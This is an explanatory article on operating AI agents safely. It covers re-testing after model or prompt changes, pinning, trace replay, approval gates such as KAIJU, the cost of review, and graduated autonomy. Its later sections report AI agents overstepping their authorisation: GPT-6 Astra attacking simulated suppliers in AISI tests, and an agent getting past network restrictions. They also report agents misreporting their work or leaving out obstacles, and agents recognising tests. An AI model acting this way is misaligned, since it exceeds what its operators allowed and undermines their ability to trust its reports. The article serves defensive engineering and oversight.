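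Such mechanisms remain uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back, and reports that undoing outside effects such as payments and deletions is rarer still. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reviewed reliability practices for agent applications, including rollback, and found that the evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with only one study from live use.

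## What must be checked again when the model or its context changes?

Suppose that for months, whenever the reporting database ran short of memory, the agent proposed plan A, the resize, and reviewers approved it. Then the team moves to a newer model, and the agent starts proposing plan B, the deletion and restore. The policy engine still rejects plan B, but some of the team's other protections relied on how the old model happened to behave.

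| Protection | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy verdicts | Hold | The engine applies the same rules to the same facts |
| Credentials | Hold | The agent still has none that can write |
| Protected backup | Holds | Neither the agent nor the executor can delete it |
| Reviewers' trust | Lapses | It rests on plans that the old model wrote |
| Tests built around plan A | Partly lapse | They time the restart but don't count rows, because a resize never lost any |
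| The agent's habit of asking before a risky step | May disappear | Nothing enforced it |

A plan that the rules send to a person is a bigger worry than plan B. For example, a resize might look like the last sixty but restart the database while the managers are closing their accounts. A reviewer who has seen sixty good resizes may approve it at a glance, even though all sixty came from a different model.

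### When an agent stops asking

In *Model Policy Changes Are Silent Breaking Changes*, a developer who writes as Pico reports that a prompt change in April 2026 made agents running Claude Opus 4.7 act immediately where they had previously asked clarifying questions. According to Pico, developers who had relied on those questions as an approval step lost that step overnight.

Anthropic's documents confirm the wording of the change but not this effect. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian edition of Anthropic's prompt archive, the version dated 16 April tells the model that people who leave minor details open usually want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". It also says that when someone asks for an action in an outside system, such as posting an update, a draft doesn't complete the task and the model should first look for a tool that can take that action.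 Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) compares the two prompts and lists the section on acting and clarifying as new.

However, Anthropic's *System prompts* says these updates apply to Claude's apps, not to the API that developers use to build their own agents. The April prompt therefore can't explain a change in an agent that runs on the API with its own instructions. Pico also promotes a product that monitors agents for changes like this one. By 30 October, Anthropic had removed the section from the prompt for the same model.

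If the only safeguard against an agent deleting something after a vague request is that the agent asks a question first, the team has no gate there. A rule that returns "ask a person" forces the same pause whatever the prompt says.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A better documented case comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026 after users complained that the coding agent had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

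| Introduced | Change | Effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce waiting | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | Worse code, with a 3% drop in one evaluation | 20 April |

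The API was unaffected, so a team with its own harness would have avoided all three problems. Pinning the model version would not have helped Claude Code users, because the models had not changed.

The second change matters most for controlling side effects, because the agent kept acting while it lost the reasons for its earlier steps. In a database repair, those reasons might include the discovery that the 02:00 snapshot was out of date. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

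The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality. The company measured the quality of the agent's work but gives no figures on dangerous actions.

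A new model may also need a different prompt. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic made that cut because its newer models work better with fewer instructions. A team changing both the model and the prompt should test the new model with the old prompt and then with the new one, to learn which change caused a difference.

### What to record

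To find out why the agent switched to plan B, the team needs a record of everything that went into the proposal.

| What to save | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|
| Model | Which model actually answered, as well as the one requested |
| Prompts and settings | The harness version, and settings such as reasoning effort |
| Tool definitions | Descriptions of tools that the provider runs |
| Retrieved documents | The text itself, since a link may later lead to something else |
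| Memory | The format version of each memory record |
| System state | Free memory, running repairs and the time |
| Calls, results and plan | The engine's verdict and the policy version behind it |

The model that answers can differ from the one requested. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted by Willison (June 2026), requests to Claude Fable 5 that trigger certain safeguards fall back to Opus 4.8. A team that saved only the requested model's name would attribute some of Opus 4.8's plans to Fable 5.

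An agent's memory is a problem because it can outlast the software that wrote it. Pan (2026), an engineer, recommends putting a version number on every memory record so that newer software can convert old records step by step instead of guessing their format. Otherwise, the agent might read "32" in an old note as gigabytes when it was the number of connections.

Even a complete record doesn't reproduce a plan exactly, because the random draws differ. But it lets the team run the same request many times under the same conditions and see how often plan B appears. If the old model also proposes plan B in one run out of ten, the update may not be the cause.

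### What pinning keeps constant

Model pinning means keeping an agent on one exact model version until someone deliberately changes it. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and configuration behind a model ID never change. Since the 4.6 generation, this includes IDs without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6. For some earlier models, Anthropic also accepts shorter aliases that point to the most recent dated version. A team that wants to pin one of those models has to use the full ID.

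The software that serves the model can still change. Anthropic says it may update parts such as the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. The agent's tools can change too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, since 7 October 2026 the web-fetching tool in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, has opened only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session. An agent that used to work out the address of a database manual itself now gets an error and may choose its repair without the manual.

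A new API version can also remove settings. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that API version 2026-10-21 rejects any request that sets a temperature, so teams using that version can't lower the temperature to reduce variation.

Pinning also ends when the provider retires the model. OpenAI and Anthropic promise these minimum notice periods, which OpenAI may shorten for safety or compliance reasons:

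| Models | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's publicly released models | 60 days |
| OpenAI's generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI's specialised versions, such as Codex models | 3 months |
| OpenAI's preview models | As little as 2 weeks |

Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would shut down on 11 December 2026. Requests to a retired model fail, so an agent stops working if its team hasn't switched models by the retirement date.

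Companies that resell access to a model set their own dates for withdrawing it. Anthropic will keep Claude Opus 5 until at least July 2027, but T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gives 30 November 2026 as the model's end date on T-Systems' service. GitHub (2026) announced in July that it was deprecating Claude Sonnet 4.6 for some Copilot customers, although Anthropic will keep that model until at least February 2027.

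Once a model is retired, the team can't return to it or repeat its runs. In its *CometAI Deprecated Model List*, the University of Texas at Dallas warns users of its AI service that a suggested replacement is "not a guaranteed behavioral match". Pinning a model version therefore mainly lets the team choose when to test a new model within the notice period. Running a model with public weights on the team's own servers avoids the retirement date, but the documents, websites and databases the agent reads will still change.

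### Replaying old requests

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and the new model before they switch. For an agent, such a replay needs more than a saved prompt, because the agent also reads and acts. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Select past requests, including rare ones and any that once led to a dangerous proposal.
2. Restore what the agent had available each time: prompts, tool definitions, documents, memory and a copy of the database in its earlier state.
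3. Replace every tool that has side effects with a simulation.
4. Run each request several times on the old model and several times on the new one.
5. Reduce each plan to its actions and arguments, and ignore the wording around them.
6. Classify the differences, and have a person look at any that fit no category.

| Category | Example of a difference from plan A | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The same resize with a different comment | Nothing |
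| Acceptable | A resize to 48 GB instead of 64 GB | The usual review |
| Forbidden | Deleting reports-prod | Investigation before the switch |

The old model has to run again because its plans vary too. ZenML's *Replay and improve*, documentation for software that replays agent runs, says that after one deliberate change, any difference comes from that change and not from noise. That can hold for the steps the software reproduces from its records. But the new model's answer is still sampled at random, so a single replay can't show whether plan B is now typical.

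Step 2 needs more than a log of what happened. A talk summarised by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, distinguishes read-only traces from the saved state needed to run an agent again. With that state, a team can also change a tool's answer, for example by making the simulated cloud provider report that no larger machine is available. If the new model then deletes the database while the old one asks for help, the team has found a difference that replaying successful resizes would not reveal.

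*The Trace Replay Your New Model Cannot Trust* (Pan, 2026) describes how a clean replay can mislead. A team replays last week's traces, finds that the old and new models disagree less than 3% of the time, and switches. A week later, the new model is forgetting context, making malformed tool calls and citing deleted documents.

One way this can happen is that the replay tests each step separately, after the old model's earlier steps. The new model then never has to deal with the results of its own choices. If it disagrees with the old model at 3% of steps, and a run has 20 steps, then

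share of runs with at least one difference = 1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%

assuming the steps are independent. For that reason, the new model should complete whole runs against simulated tools, and the team should compare the final plans.

Replays can also go wrong for technical reasons. Newer Claude models return their reasoning in blocks that the harness sends back with the next request. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic drops these blocks if they come from an unrelated account, but the request still succeeds. A team that replays live conversations from a separate test account could test the model without its earlier reasoning and not notice. With Fable 5.2, sending back a block after editing the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message causes a visible error.

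Saved runs are also useful for new checks. LangChain documents how to test a changed agent against traces from live use, and Databricks' *Backfill historical traces with scorers* explains how to apply a new check to old traces. After discovering plan B, the team could search the old model's runs for unnoticed deletions. In Databricks' tool, the team would have to set a start date, because the search covers only the last seven days by default.

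### Testing the verdict instead of the text

A test that requires the exact text of plan A fails whenever the model rephrases it, so people soon ignore the failures. A more useful test lets the plan vary but requires the same verdict from the gate.

| What the agent proposes | Test for the text of plan A | Test for the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A in different words | Fails | Passes, because the gate asks a person |
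| A resize to 48 GB | Fails | Passes, because the gate asks a person |
| Plan B | Fails | Passes, because the gate denies it |
| Plan B after a faulty edit to the rules | Fails | Fails, because the gate allows it |

The first test fails in every row, whether the change is a new phrase or a deleted database. The second test fails only when the gate makes a mistake, and it remains valid when the team changes models.

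The verdict test needs a second measure alongside it, because a model that always proposed plan B would pass every time without repairing anything. The team should also measure how many requests end in a plan that the gate doesn't deny and that works on a copy, with fast reports and no missing rows. Testing for those results removes the old assumption that the repair will be a resize. A sudden rise in denied plans is a useful warning too, even if the gate catches every one.

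### What 100 clean replays can show

Suppose the new model produces no forbidden plan in 100 independent replays. If its true rate of forbidden plans is p, the chance of such a clean result is

P(no forbidden plan in n replays) = (1 − p)^n

With p = 3% and n = 100, this is 0.97^100, or about 0.05. A model that proposes something forbidden in 3% of its plans would therefore pass this test about one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, the team can conclude only that the rate is below about 3%. The limit falls roughly as 3/n:

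| Replays without a forbidden plan | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the team makes five repair requests a week, a 3% rate means a forbidden plan about once every seven weeks. One forbidden plan in the 100 replays would raise the upper limit on that rate to about 4.7%.

Small tests are much better at finding common changes than rare ones. If the new model proposes plan B half the time, five replays have a 97% chance of revealing it. The switch in the running example would show up within minutes, but a model that chooses deletion once in 500 runs would probably pass 100 replays.

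The calculation also assumes that the replays resemble future requests. Running one request a hundred times reveals little about how the model will handle others. More runs are cheap (3,000 would cost $375 at 12.5 cents each, which is what Soteria cost per airline task with GPT-5.4-mini), but varied, realistic requests are scarce. If five new ones arrive each week, a team will have only about 43 by the end of Anthropic's 60 days of notice. Few teams can show by testing alone that a rare deletion won't happen, so the forbid rule has to stay however well the new model performs.

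### A parallel trial without authority

After the replays, the new model can run alongside the old one on live requests. Both propose a plan for each request, but only the old model's plans can reach the executor. The gate evaluates the new model's plans and records the verdicts, and reviewers look at a sample. This tests the new model on current documents and data that the saved runs don't contain. Each agent should explore its own copy of them.

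The trial still can't show how the new model handles the consequences of its own actions. If the old model's resize succeeds, nobody learns what would have happened after the rewritten query the new model proposed.

Disagreement between the old and new models can also cast doubt on earlier decisions. Pan (2026) imagines a company whose new model, during such a trial, classifies 4% of refund requests differently, usually with better judgement. The company then has to decide what to do about the ninety days of refunds the old model has already handled. A database team might similarly discover that it has been paying for larger machines when a better query would have been enough. The team should decide before the trial which past decisions it would reopen.

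The team can widen the new model's permissions gradually by giving the new agent its own identity in the policy. At first, the rules let it only read and propose. The team could then permit snapshots, later resizes with close review, and finally everything the old agent could do. People change the policy at each step after looking at the results, and the old agent stays available in the meantime.

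To return to an earlier version of an agent, a team needs both the old model and the other resources that version used. DigitalOcean, for example, lets customers restore an earlier version only if its knowledge bases, connections to other agents and functions, and guardrails still exist. A team should therefore keep these until the new agent has its full permissions, and complete the change well before the old model's retirement date.

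An update can also cause errors in runs that are already in progress. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives the example of a fraud-detection agent whose tool rates transactions from 0 to 10. If the tool returns 8 and an update changes the scale to 0–100 before the agent acts, the agent could treat a highly suspicious transaction as harmless. The simplest remedy is to let each run finish with the model, prompt and tools it started with.

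### When an old approval lapses

A new model ends some approvals but not others.

| Approval | Does a new model end it? | What else ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A saved plan waiting to run | No, unless the plan leaves choices to the model | Changed content, or a relevant change in the database |
| Permission to resize without review | Yes | A new system prompt, tool definition or memory format |
| A compiled workflow | Only for steps that call a model | Changes to the code or the tools it uses |
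| A written policy | No, but people should look for gaps | Changed systems or requirements |

If a colleague approved plan A on Friday and the team replaces the model on Saturday, the executor can still run the resize on Monday, provided the preconditions hold. The colleague approved that specific plan, and the executor doesn't use the model. A standing permission needs to be checked again, because the team granted it based on the old model's record.

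Software can enforce this with a fingerprint of the model ID, system prompt, tool definitions and memory format. The gate stores the fingerprint when someone grants a standing permission. If the current fingerprint differs from the stored one, the gate again requires human approval until someone renews the permission.

The fingerprint doesn't detect changes on the provider's side, such as a new safety classifier, so standing permissions also need an expiry date. The team can also run a fixed set of requests every night with simulated tools. A set of 20 requests has a 99% chance of revealing a change that affects one plan in five, but only an 18% chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred.

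## How much control does each kind of action need?

To repair the slow database, the agent might read monitoring data fifty times, take one snapshot and resize one machine. If every action needed a colleague's approval, the team would have to request 52 approvals, though only the resize would need much thought. *Predictable task execution*, guidance from Amazon Web Services for companies that build agents, lists treating every action the same as a common problem. Requiring approval for every action delays routine work, while requiring none lets serious changes through without oversight.

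Reviewing every action equally also causes approval fatigue, which weakens the reviews that matter most. AWS recommends matching oversight to an action's risk and reversibility, in three tiers: the agent acts alone, acts and notifies someone, or waits for approval. Each team still has to decide which actions belong in which tier.

### Three questions about an action

A team can rank actions by asking whether anyone could undo a mistake, how far it could spread and how soon someone would notice it. Here are six actions, roughly from least to most control:

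| Action | Can anyone undo a mistake? | How far can it spread? | How soon would someone notice? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read monitoring data | Nothing to undo | Heavy queries slow the reports | Minutes | The agent acts alone, within a query limit |
| Rewrite one chart's query | Yes | Everyone who relies on the chart | Minutes if it is slow, weeks if the totals are slightly wrong | Review, then a staged release that compares totals |
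| Plan A: resize the database | Yes, except for the downtime | Everyone who uses the reports | Minutes | A person approves it |
| Email all customers about a new price | No | Every customer | Hours, once they reply | A person approves it, and software holds the email for an hour |
| Plan B: delete and restore from the 02:00 snapshot | No, twelve hours of entries are gone | Everyone who uses the reports, and decisions based on them | At once for the downtime, perhaps a month for missing rows | Forbidden |
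| Widen the agent's own permissions | Yes, but not what the agent did with them | Every later action | Perhaps never | Only a person may do it |

The worst answer should count most. In the PocketOS deletion, the founder noticed within minutes, but the company had no usable recent backup of its own, so noticing early wasn't enough to recover the data. Averaging the answers would make the deletion look moderate because it was noticed quickly and affected one company's data.

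The answers also depend on one another. A way back helps only if

time to notice + time to respond < time the way back stays open

Suppose the team keeps an old database for seven days after moving to a new one. If the team finds missing rows only when it reads the monthly report, the old copy may already be gone. The team could reverse the mistake if it kept the old copy for 40 days, or if it ran a nightly script to compare the rows in the two databases.

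The ranking applies to an action together with its arguments and timing. Growing the reporting database to 64 GB is a modest risk, while shrinking it to 8 GB could stop every report. Even growing it needs more care on the day the managers close their accounts.

### KAIJU's gate

A ranking gives no protection if the agent can choose its own rank. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a system that divides the decision among several parties, none of which is the model:

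| Part of the gate | Who sets it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The organisation's policy | Lists the tools the agent may use, with an optional cap on each |
| Impact | The tool's author | Rates a call 0 for reading, 1 for writing or 2 for deleting |
| Intent | Whoever starts the task | Sets the highest impact the task may have |
| Clearance | An outside service | Decides whether this user may affect this resource |

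A tool call runs only if all three of these conditions hold:

tool ∈ scope
impact(tool, arguments) ≤ min(intent, the tool's cap)
clearance = allow

Intent is 0 for a routine scheduled job, 1 for a human operator and 2 for an explicit override. If a nightly job started the database agent, the agent could read monitoring data but couldn't resize anything. If a colleague started it with an intent of 1, the resize could go ahead but the deletion would fail. If the clearance service doesn't respond, the gate refuses the call.

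Three levels are too few to express the ranking above. In an example from Guerin and Guerin, a user with an intent of 1 asks to delete a temporary file, and the gate blocks the request because deletion is rated 2. Deleting the reports-prod database would get the same rating. If someone raised the intent to 2 to clear out temporary files, only the tool's cap and the clearance service would still protect the database. A resize and an email to every customer would presumably both count as writing, although only the resize is reversible. A tool's author can make the rating depend on the arguments, for example by rating an email higher if it has thousands of recipients. For general tools such as a command line, KAIJU rates commands by matching patterns in their text, which Guerin and Guerin list as a limitation.

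KAIJU doesn't tell the model why a call failed, so that the model can't probe for the limits of the policy. The model then tries another tool or other arguments. Guerin and Guerin consider this persistence an advantage over stopping to ask. In one astronomy task, an ordinary ReAct agent found that a Python library was missing and after 12 seconds asked the user whether to install it. KAIJU took another route and produced a result in 31.7 seconds. This persistence is convenient for astronomy, but it is more important that the gate covers every route when an agent keeps looking for ways around a blocked change to a live system.

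Guerin and Guerin measured speed and task completion, not safety. In a 40-question test, KAIJU's fastest mode was slightly slower than ReAct on simple questions (3.9 seconds against 3.6) but faster on the hardest ten (25.2 seconds against 43.7). It completed all ten of those, while ReAct completed eight. On 127 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, another KAIJU mode answered 15.7% correctly and ReAct 12.6%, a difference of four questions. All these tests used GPT-4.1, an older model.

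Both systems ran behind the same gate, so the comparison can't show what the gate contributes. The differences come from planning ahead and running tools in parallel. Guerin and Guerin don't report how many harmful actions the gate stopped or how many legitimate ones it refused. In their conclusion, they promise "safety at no cost" because a gate decision takes less than a millisecond, but wrong refusals also block legitimate work.

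### What a review is worth

Human review costs far more than a millisecond, so it matters where a team spends it. The expected loss that one review prevents is

value = share of changes that are bad × share of those that review catches × cost of a failure

Suppose 1% of changes are bad, review catches 60% of them, and each review costs $50. If a failure costs $2,000, a review saves an average of $12 (0.01 × 0.6 × $2,000), which is $38 less than it costs. If a failure costs $200,000, it saves an average of $1,200. Review pays for itself once a failure costs more than about $8,300.

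Reviewing every change equally can cost more than it saves. Suppose 99 of 100 changes could each cause a $2,000 failure and one could cause a $200,000 failure. Reviewing all 100 costs $5,000 and prevents an expected $2,388 in losses. Reviewing only the change that could cause the larger failure costs $50 and prevents an expected $1,200.

A team usually knows only one of the four inputs, the cost of a review, and its figure often leaves out the cost of waiting. The share of bad changes is uncertain because some faults are never found. To measure how many bad changes reviewers catch, someone has to plant some, as Anthropic did in its experiment on permission prompts. Its testers caught 13.6%, and at that rate a $50 review would pay off only if a failure cost at least about $36,800. The cost of a serious failure is the hardest input to estimate, because most companies have had few or none.

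Rough estimates are often good enough, though. If the share of bad changes were between 0.33% and 3%, the break-even point would be between about $2,800 and $25,000, so review would still be worthwhile for the $200,000 failure and wasteful for the $2,000 one. An average understates the value of review when one failure could ruin the company, because a business that loses all its customer records may not survive to benefit from the savings on other changes.

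### What several gates add

Suppose three gates each miss 20% of bad changes. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If they all miss the same ones, 20% of bad changes still get through. Among 10,000 changes with 100 bad ones, that means 20 failures instead of about one.

Each further gate is also worth less than the one before, even when the misses are independent. With 1% of changes bad and $200,000 per failure, the three gates prevent these expected losses per change:

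| Gate | Bad changes that reach it | Expected loss prevented per change |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | $1,600 |
| Second | 20% | $320 |
| Third | 4% | $64 |

If each gate costs $50 per change, the third barely pays for itself. If it misses the same bad changes as the other two, it is worth nothing. More gates also reject more good changes. If each gate independently rejects 5% of them, three together reject about 14%.

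Gates should use different evidence so that they are less likely to miss the same problems. A trial that measures response time, a reviewer who reads the trial's results and monitoring that tracks response time would all accept plan B. A rule against deletion, a script that counts rows and a colleague who knows how the managers use the reports draw on more varied evidence. A second AI reviewer often makes the same mistakes as the first.

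Even different gates can share a source of error. If the inventory wrongly lists reports-prod as a test database, the rule will permit its deletion, and the reviewer may see "test" and approve it. A team should check which facts several gates rely on and verify those facts separately.

### Does a better model deserve more authority?

If a new model makes fewer mistakes, the formula gives each review a lower value, so a team can reasonably review less. People who favour looser controls add that an agent is much less useful if it stops for permission at every step, because the user might as well do the work themselves.

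OpenAI made a similar case when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that users could delegate to Astra with more confidence, citing a new test based on the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without safeguards, Sol overstepped its limits in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

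The UK government's AI Security Institute got a very different result with the same model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it attacked even though its instructions prohibited everything not on a list. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless.

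The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation. Still, the same two models ranked in opposite order on the two tests. A clean result in one kind of situation is therefore weak evidence about another, and a database repair doesn't closely resemble either test.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it also misreported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely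 to give up early, but it sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits.

This is good evidence that capability doesn't ensure restraint, because the same model became more capable and less restrained. The persistence that makes an agent useful for a hard repair can also lead it to bypass a restriction that someone put there on purpose. The case doesn't show that models inevitably get worse at staying in scope as they become more capable, since OpenAI had reported an improvement one version earlier.

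OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Both findings matter to anyone who wants to loosen controls because an agent has a good record. That record should come from the executor's logs and the monitoring data, since the agent's own reports may omit problems.

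OpenAI calls alignment its main protection, but it also tightened the limits around its own models. It had paused training of its most capable systems after an agent got past network restrictions in September. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with stored copies of web pages in place of live internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also says training resumed only after the company had cut off internet access. This decision was about training, and OpenAI's customers may reasonably choose differently for a model that has passed its release tests.

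How far a good record can settle the dispute depends on the cost of a failure. A $50 review that catches 60% of bad changes stops paying for itself when the share of bad changes falls below

50 / (0.6 × cost of a failure)

For a $2,000 failure the limit is about 4.2%, and for a $200,000 failure it is about 0.042%, or one change in 2,400. To show with 95% confidence that the true share of bad proposals is below the limit, the team would need about 70 proposals in a row without a bad one for the $2,000 failure and about 7,200 for the $200,000 failure. At five repair requests a week, the first takes 14 weeks and the second almost 28 years, and the count restarts with a new model. A good record can therefore justify wider authority over cheap, reversible changes, but few teams will have a long enough record for costly failures. For those, it makes more sense to limit the damage with delays and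 protected backups.

### Graduated autonomy in practice

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with little authority and gains more for particular actions as it builds a track record. AWS describes five levels of maturity for companies that use agents. At the lowest level, every action gets the same review or no review. At the middle level, the company uses a documented risk framework to sort actions into the three tiers, and at the highest, it uses monitoring data to keep adjusting them.

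Dodds (2026), in *AI agent guardrails for your team, without killing autonomy*, describes a hypothetical agent that sorts new GitHub issues overnight and closes duplicates. It works well for two weeks, then misreads a malformed issue and closes 140 issues by morning. The example fits the arithmetic above, because two good weeks are weak evidence that an agent won't make a rare mistake.

Dodds proposes moving the risky step into reviewed code that closes at most five issues per run, and only if their titles match. The agent can still act alone, but a mistake affects at most five issues instead of 140. In the article, published on the blog of Kody, a service for connecting agents to other software, Dodds sorts actions into three groups: those an agent may take unattended, those that need a person's involvement and those reserved for people. Only people may change who has access or loosen the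 limits, though agents may tighten them.

The team with the slow database could apply this to resizes, if a bad one would cost it about $2,000. At first, every resize needs approval. After 70 proposals in a row without a bad one, a person changes the policy so that the agent can resize without approval within fixed limits, such as between 32 and 64 GB and outside working hours, and the team receives a notice each time. The count has to include proposals that reviewers rejected, because otherwise the mistakes they caught would not count against the agent. A bad resize or a new model automatically brings back the approval requirement.

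Neither AWS nor Dodds gives figures on the effects of moving an action to a looser tier, such as additional failures or time saved for reviewers. Guerin and Guerin's tests don't cover this either, because KAIJU's limits don't change with an agent's record. A team that loosens a control therefore has to measure the effect itself.

Checking a random sample is a common way to do that, but it finds problems slowly when the action is rare. If the team makes five resizes a week and a colleague inspects one in ten, the colleague inspects one every two weeks. Even if one resize in ten started going wrong, the first bad one would turn up in the sample after 20 weeks on average. A script that checks every resize for missing rows and long downtime would probably find the problem within two or three weeks, and it costs almost nothing to run.
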